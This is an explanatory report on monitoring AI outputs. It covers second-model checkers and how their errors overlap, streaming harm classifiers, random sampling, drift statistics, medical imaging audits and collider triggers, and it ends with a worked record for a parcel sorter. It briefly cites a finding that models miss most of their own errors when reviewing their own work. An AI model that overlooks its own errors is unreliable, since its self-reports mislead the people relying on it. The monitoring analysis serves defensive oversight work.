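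Other results look much better for second models as checkers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined three leading models that checked the work of AI agents. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16 per cent on research tasks and 21 per cent on programming tasks.

These findings don't necessarily conflict. The 87 per cent covers only questions that several models had already got wrong, while the 16 and 21 per cent describe how often models go wrong on the same cases. Two models may rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer when they do. The tasks also differ, since a legal question can have one plausible wrong answer that every model gives.

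When an owner compares two models' outputs, the figure that matters is the share of the main model's errors that the second model repeats. Suppose the main model makes 1,000 errors. If the second model is also wrong on 300 of them, and gives the same wrong answer in 87 per cent of those 300, the comparison misses 261 errors and flags the other 739. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap directly, by recording how often the checker accepts the main model's actual errors.

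#### What a different checker gains

A model is probably the worst checker of its own mistakes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) cites a test of 14 models that, on average, missed 64.5 per cent of their own errors when checking their work. The models caught the same errors when the researchers presented them as coming from elsewhere.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether an outside model helps find more errors than the model that wrote the work finds by itself. The test used 30 AI-written items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote them, each in a fresh session, found 42.7 per cent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a strong model from another company raised the total to 56.7 per cent.

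The outside model may have helped find the extra errors because it was capable as well as because it was different from the original. Two reviews by the strong outside model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, and a small, cheap outside model did no better than the original model reviewing itself. An owner who adds a weak second model for variety may therefore gain nothing.

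Building the two systems in different ways can help more. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) paired programs that did the same job. Pairing a human-written program with an AI-written one improved reliability more than pairing two of the same kind. In some cases, the mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent.

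Using different data can also help. Nagao and Machida build some of their combinations from several cameras instead of several models. A different kind of sensor can also check a camera model, but mainly on shape and position, according to Ferreira and colleagues. A laser scanner can show that a sign stands beside the road, but not whether the speed limit on it is 30 or 80.

### Checking text and speech as they stream

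Generated text arrives piece by piece, so a classifier can read the beginning while the model is still producing the rest. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a response one sentence-sized chunk at a time. The average response in its tests has 160 tokens, which are words or parts of words, in 16 chunks, and each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. The delay depends on how the developer arranges the checks:

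| Arrangement | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Check the whole response at the end | 36 ms, but the reader has to wait for the complete response or see unchecked text |
| Stop after every chunk until the check is finished | 16 × 36 = 576 ms |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 ms, if writing a chunk takes at least that long |

Checking while the model writes is clearly the best of these if the model isn't too fast. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measured 9.8 milliseconds per token for one fairly small language model, or 98 milliseconds for a ten-token chunk, so each check would finish with time to spare. If a faster model wrote a chunk in 20 milliseconds, it would have to wait 16 milliseconds for each of the first 15 checks, and the total delay would rise to 276 milliseconds. That is still short compared with the several-second lag of live speech translation. A speech system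 has to finish the check before it plays the words, because it can't take them back.

Some classifiers check every token. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each token as safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, so other software can interrupt the response almost at once. But frequent checks give a classifier more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one harmless token in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the software will interrupt about 15 per cent of harmless 160-token responses.

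*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) proposes stopping a response only after the classifier has flagged a set number of tokens. In the same example, waiting for a second flag reduces the wrongly interrupted responses to about 1 per cent, but the reader may see more of a harmful response before it stops. Real errors aren't independent, since a medical answer may contain many words that look alarming. The developer therefore has to measure accuracy on whole responses as well as on single tokens.

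These classifiers look for harmful language rather than wrong answers. If a translator drops the word "not" from a patient's sentence about an allergy, the remaining words are harmless, so a classifier that reads only the translation has nothing to flag. To catch the mistake, the checker also needs the patient's original words. A second translation model could compare the two versions, provided it doesn't miss the same word.

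## Checking outputs afterwards, and when the findings should reopen the decision

When no rule, fallback or second model can stop a wrong output in time, the owner can still look for it afterwards and fix the cause before it harms many others. Most owners can use at least one of four checks to do this.

| Check | What it detects | How late | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random sample | The error rate, and kinds of error nobody expected | Hours to months, depending on how common errors are | Very rare errors, and errors that readers can't recognise |
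| Results that arrive later | Outputs that turned out to be wrong | Days to years | Cases in which the output itself prevented the result |
| Drift statistics | Changes in the inputs or outputs | Minutes to days | Errors that leave the statistics unchanged |
| Complaints and overrides | Errors that somebody noticed | Minutes to never | Errors that nobody noticed |

### A random sample for people to read

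Suppose a system produces two million outputs a day, and a program randomly picks 300 of them for a person to read. At ten seconds each, the reading takes 50 minutes a day. After 100 days, reviewers have read 30,000 outputs. If all of them were correct, the rule of three implies that the error rate is probably below one in 10,000.

Reviewers will notice a sudden change in much less than a hundred days. If a faulty update makes one output in 100 wrong, they will find the first error after reading 100 outputs on average, which is a third of a day's sample. The table's figures depend on the program drawing the sample around the clock and somebody reading it promptly.

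| Error rate | Outputs read before the first error, on average | Time | Wrong outputs by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 8 hours | 6,667 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.3 days | 6,667 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 33 days | 6,667 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 333 days | 6,667 |

The last column stays the same because reviewers read one output in 6,667, so they find about one in every 6,667 wrong outputs, however common errors are. An owner who wants to find the first error after 1,000 wrong outputs needs reviewers to read 2,000 outputs a day.

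A single error doesn't prove that anything has changed. If the usual error rate is one in 10,000, reviewers will find an error about once a month anyway. The owner could decide to act when reviewers find two or more in one day's sample. At the usual rate, that happens by chance about once in six years. If the rate jumps to one in 100, reviewers have an 80 per cent chance of finding that many on the first full day.

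The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many outputs people read. Reading 300 out of two million gives an estimate almost as precise as reading 300 out of 20,000.

The sample has to be random because errors often cluster. If reviewers read only the first 300 outputs produced each morning, they will never see a camera fail at dusk. If they choose outputs that look interesting, they will find more errors than a random sample would contain and won't be able to estimate the overall error rate.

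The sample must also include outputs that triggered no alarm. Suppose a monitor flagged 900 wrong outputs last month and 300 this month. Reviewers who read only flagged outputs would think errors seem to have fallen by two-thirds. The model may have improved, or the monitor may have stopped recognising some of its errors, and reviewers can't tell which without reading unflagged outputs. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, describes a simple audit with this gap. Staff review every chest X-ray on which the software reported a collapsed lung, so they learn how often its warnings are right but not how many collapsed lungs it missed.

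Small groups need extra sampling. If one conversation in 10,000 on a translation service is in Maltese, a random sample of 300 conversations a day will include about one in Maltese a month. The owner can sample another 20 Maltese conversations a day and give them less weight in the overall error rate.

### Results that arrive later

Sometimes the right answers become known without anyone reviewing the outputs, and a program can then check every output, not just a sample, against them. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends regular audits of imaging software, ideally against pathology results or what finally happened to the patient. If neither is available, staff can use the radiologist's report or a later scan.

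A report is a weaker standard because the radiologist may have made the same mistake as the software. In the college's more thorough audit for collapsed lungs, experts review only cases where the software and the report disagree. If both missed a collapsed lung, the audit counts the case as correct.

Owners also have to allow for results that have not yet arrived. Suppose 60 per cent of customers' disputes reach a bank within 30 days. If the bank calculates June's fraud rate at the end of July and compares it with January's, fraud will seem to have fallen by about 40 per cent even if it has not changed. The bank should compare June's rate with January's as it stood 30 days after January ended.

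Late results are worth waiting for because they can reveal changes that don't show up in the inputs. For example, customers' disputes would eventually reveal the kind of change in fraud that Solozobov's indicators missed.

Checking outputs afterwards can also reveal problems that testing missed. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) examines records from BEACON, a model in clinical use that predicts circulatory and respiratory failure. The model partly used a recent laboratory test as a sign that doctors were worried, so a patient's risk score could fall when no new results came in, and doctors might mistake this for recovery. An earlier test on stored data had found that the problem had only a minor effect.

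The same records showed that the model's accuracy depended on age, which an overall figure would have hidden. For respiratory failure, its AUROC was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or older. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who later develops respiratory failure than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

### Statistics on inputs and outputs

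Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 papers and web publications and distinguish three kinds of drift. For a fraud model, they might look like this:

- **Data drift** is a change in the inputs, such as more payments from abroad.
- **Concept drift** is a change in the link between inputs and the right answer, for example when thieves switch to small purchases.
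- **Label drift** is a change in the model's outputs, such as a rise in the share of payments it blocks.

Engineers can measure the first and third without ground truth, so they often use them as a substitute for the error rate. This can work well. At one breast-screening site, the share of studies that the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly half after a routine software upgrade to the mammography system, according to the Royal College of Radiologists. Anyone could see that something was wrong without knowing which women had cancer. The upgrade had changed the contrast of the images, and the site fixed the problem by setting a new threshold.

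At high volume, a change like this shows up quickly. If a model scores two million payments a day and blocks 0.2 per cent of them, it blocks about 28 every ten minutes. The model blocks about 83 in the same time when that share triples.

Smaller changes are hard to see on any one day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the daily departures from normal. Suppose reviewers usually find three errors a day and the rate creeps up to five. A day with five errors isn't unusual even at the old rate. Each day, a program adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts four, resetting the total to zero if it is negative. The total stays low at the old rate but grows by about one a day at the new one, so an alarm set at ten would alert the owner after about ten days. The researchers who studied BEACON's records used a CUSUM on 18-day periods to track the gap in accuracy between men and women.

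Statistics can't reveal an error that leaves them unchanged. For example, a fraud model can keep blocking 0.2 per cent of payments but start blocking the wrong ones. The statistics can also change for harmless reasons, such as Christmas shopping, so an alarm is a reason to read more outputs but doesn't show that the model has got worse.

### Complaints and overrides

Complaints take little effort to collect and can reveal harm that nobody thought to look for. The Royal College of Radiologists gives a hypothetical example of software that moves urgent head scans to the top of the reading list. The software was not designed for children, so it didn't move up the scan of a child with a brain bleed. The radiographer noticed the bleed but assumed the software would flag it. After a radiologist found the scan hours later, the department began moving every child's head scan to the top of the list,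 whatever the software did.

Overrides are cases in which a person rejects an output. If radiologists used to disagree with the software on 3 per cent of suspected collapsed lungs and now disagree on 8 per cent, the college suggests reviewing those cases and monitoring more closely. That rise could be chance if each audit covered only 100 cases, but not if each covered 1,000.

Both methods depend on somebody noticing the error, and a missing alarm is easy to overlook. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't tell how the model performed overall. The hospital had the records needed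 to find the failure, but somebody had to compare them with the alerts.

### Six models and a brain scan

Hospitals often can't look inside the AI they buy, and checking its results by hand takes radiologists' time. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested a monitoring method meant to avoid both problems. They used it at Stanford on a commercial model for detecting bleeding in head CT scans.

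Researchers trained five neural networks of different designs to do the same job as a commercial model that reads medical scans, using up to 18,370 scans from a public collection. Each network gives its own yes-or-no answer, and a program counts how many agree with the commercial model. The count can guide a radiologist while the patient is waiting, and a hospital can also collect the counts and study them later.

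The researchers tried this on 2,919 scans whose correct answers they knew:

| | Commercial model right | Commercial model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The commercial model was wrong on 9 per cent of scans when all five agreed, and on 35 per cent when at least one disagreed. So disagreement is a useful warning, and it accompanied 77 per cent of the errors.

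The other 138 errors are more worrying because full agreement might reassure a doctor. They mostly involved very small bleeds or features that looked like blood. The published counts imply that the commercial model missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the test and all five networks agreed with it on 117 of those. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could increase the risk of misdiagnosis.

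The warnings are more useful where bleeds are more common. Among scans that the commercial model called clear, the researchers marked only those on which all five networks disagreed with it. Where 30 per cent of patients had a bleed, reviewing the marked scans improved accuracy by 3.4 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. Where 5 per cent had one, accuracy improved by only 0.41 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per cent. These gains assume that a radiologist who takes a second look is always right.

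The researchers also propose tracking agreement over days, weeks or months. If the five networks suddenly disagree with the commercial model more often, the cause may be a new scanner or different patients. They did not test this use. Tracking agreement would also miss a change that caused the same errors in all six models, so the hospital would still need radiologists to read a random sample.

### How many hospitals check

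A US government survey suggests that most hospitals do some checking after they start using a model. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in their patient-record systems in 2024. Of those, 79 per cent said they evaluated or monitored models after introducing them, but only 58 per cent did so for all or most of their models. Another 18 per cent didn't know.

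These figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. About half of those invited responded, usually through the person in charge of health IT, and a hospital that had evaluated a model only once could answer yes. Monitoring seems worse for imaging software. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues at Stanford, 2026) says that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, and that most reviews cover only a small amount of hand-labelled data.

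The 18 per cent may be the most useful figure for other owners. Three-quarters of the hospitals said several groups were accountable for evaluating their AI. When several groups are accountable, each can assume that another is doing the work.

### Collisions that nobody can get back

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva collides protons about 40 million times a second, far too often for its detectors to store everything. At the CMS detector, an automatic filter called the Level-1 trigger keeps about 100,000 of these events a second and permanently discards the other 99.75 per cent. It has 3.8 microseconds for each decision, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025).

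Most triggers select events that match patterns physicists expect. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes two machine-learning triggers that CMS also ran in 2024 to select anything unusual. AXOL1TL uses the particles and energy sums that the detector has already identified, while CICADA works directly on the energy deposits. Both build on autoencoders, as some learned monitors do. AXOL1TL takes 50 nanoseconds, according to *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025). Together, the two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024.

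To find out what a trigger discards, physicists need events that it didn't select, which they call zero-bias data. CMS trains both of its machine-learning triggers on these data. ATLAS, another of the collider's detectors, records about ten zero-bias events a second, or one in four million, according to *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024). An ordinary trigger starts the recording, but the detector stores what happens one lap of the protons later, so the content of the stored event doesn't affect its selection. The method also records more events when collisions are more frequent, and an owner should likewise sample more outputs at busy times.

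A random sample contains few of the energetic events that physicists care about most. ATLAS therefore also collects a sample that combines random events with extra energetic ones, and physicists weight the events to correct for the extras. *Operation of the ATLAS trigger system in Run 2* (2020) explains that physicists use this sample to validate triggers and to predict how many events each would select. ATLAS trained its own anomaly trigger, GELATO, on a sample of this kind. According to Giacalone's *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026), GELATO's first stage selects one event a second, and its developers are studying how to reach the target of 500.

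Even this sampling can't show whether a trigger misses something extremely rare. If one event in a trillion contained a new particle, a random sample of ten events a second would take, on average, more than 3,000 years of continuous running to include one. Physicists therefore also test the triggers on simulated new particles and check whether known ones appear in the selected data. Vami reports clear signs of the Z boson, a heavy particle discovered decades ago, in the events that AXOL1TL selected.

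Physicists monitor these triggers because an unnoticed fault could distort years of measurements, even though a wrong decision by a trigger hurts nobody and no person could check it in time. The owner of a system whose outputs are harmless should therefore also ask what decisions people will base on them later.

### When an output hides its own error

Late checks have two limits that more staff can't remove. One is that they can't undo harm:

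> harm before anyone acts = outputs per day × error rate × share of errors that do harm × days until someone acts

Suppose a system produces two million outputs a day, one in 100 outputs is wrong, and one in 1,000 of those errors harms someone. If it takes two days for anyone to act, 40 people will have been harmed by then. That may be acceptable if each of them loses an hour, but if each loses a finger, the owner needs a check that catches errors before they cause harm, or shouldn't run the system.

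The other limit is that an output can determine which results anyone can observe later. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term "selective labels" for results that exist only for accepted cases, such as loans that a bank granted. If a fraud model starts to block every payment from a small bank, none of those payments can lead to a dispute. The fraud rate among approved payments may even fall, so the late results look better.

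Much as at the collider, the remedy is to let a small random share of the blocked payments through. Suppose the model blocks 2,000 payments a day and the owner approves 20 of them at random. If half of those are fraudulent and the average payment is €80, this costs €800 a day. After 50 days the owner has 1,000 results and can estimate the share of wrong blocks to within about three percentage points. Capping the size of these payments would reduce the cost, but the owner would then learn nothing about larger ones.

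In medicine, a model's output can also change the outcome it predicts. If a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors therefore treat the patient less, the death makes the prediction look correct. A warning that leads a nurse to prevent heart failure later looks like a false alarm. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a partial solution called a hold-out set, a group of patients who receive standard care whatever the model predicts. Their outcomes allow an unbiased check of the model, but withholding a useful warning may be unethical.

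An owner who isn't sure whether outputs affect results can test this with the method in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which intervenes on a set number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. The paper suggests repeating the test because the answer can change over time.

### What a decision not to monitor should record

An owner who decides not to check outputs in real time should write down why, and what would change the decision. Otherwise the next manager will see no record of harm and may not know that nobody was monitoring the system. Rao and colleagues describe best practice for monitoring as at an early stage, so owners can't copy an accepted form.

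Here is a record for a hypothetical parcel sorter. A camera photographs each label, and a model reads the address and picks one of 40 chutes within 200 milliseconds.

| Entry | Parcel sorter |
|---|---|
| Decision | Nobody and nothing checks the choice of chute before the parcel drops. This applies to software version 4.2 |
| Assumptions | A wrong chute delays a parcel by one day and does no other harm. The site handles no medicines. Fences keep people away from the belt, whatever the software does |
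| Volume | 200,000 parcels a day |
| Error estimate | 1 in 1,000, from 30 errors in a trial of 30,000 parcels. That means about 200 late parcels a day |
| Fallback | Sorting by barcode at half speed. Any shift leader can switch to it within five minutes |
| Sample kept | Photographs and chosen chutes for 300 random parcels a day, including those the model read with high confidence. A clerk checks them the same day |
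| Late results | Depots scan parcels that reach them by mistake, usually the next day |
| Owner | The quality manager, whose bonus doesn't depend on sorting speed |

The quality manager has to reopen the decision after any of these events:

- The clerk finds at least 3 wrong chutes in one day's sample, or at least 18 in 30 days.
- Depots report more than 400 misrouted parcels on three days in a row.
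- The share of labels that the model can't read, normally 2 per cent, stays above 4 per cent for an hour.
- Volume exceeds 300,000 parcels a day for a week.
- A customer who ships medicines signs a contract.
- The site installs a new software version or a new camera.
- Anyone reports an injury, or a delay that did serious harm.
- Twelve months pass without a review.

The thresholds for the sample follow from the error estimate. At one error in 1,000, the clerk will find three or more in a day by chance about once in nine months, which is a tolerable rate of unnecessary reviews. If the error rate jumps to one in 100, the clerk has a 58 per cent chance of finding three or more on the first day and an 82 per cent chance of doing so within two days. The 30-day count is for detecting slower changes. The clerk should find about nine errors in that time, or about 18 if the error rate doubled.

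The stored photographs are also useful when the software changes. Engineers can run the old and new versions on the same 30,000 labels and have a person look at every disagreement. The Royal College of Radiologists reports such a comparison after an update to software that measures lung nodules. The two versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80 per cent of cases, and in about 20 per cent of patients the measured sizes differed enough to alter the follow-up.

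The owner should set all these numbers before launch, because once the system is running it is easy to excuse a bad week. Reopening the decision may or may not lead to more monitoring. If the depots report 500 misrouted parcels a day because one depot moved, the quality manager can correct the address list and keep the decision. But if a pharmacy becomes a customer, a late parcel may leave a patient without insulin, so the manager has to estimate the harm again and may need a second program that compares each address with the barcode before the parcel drops.
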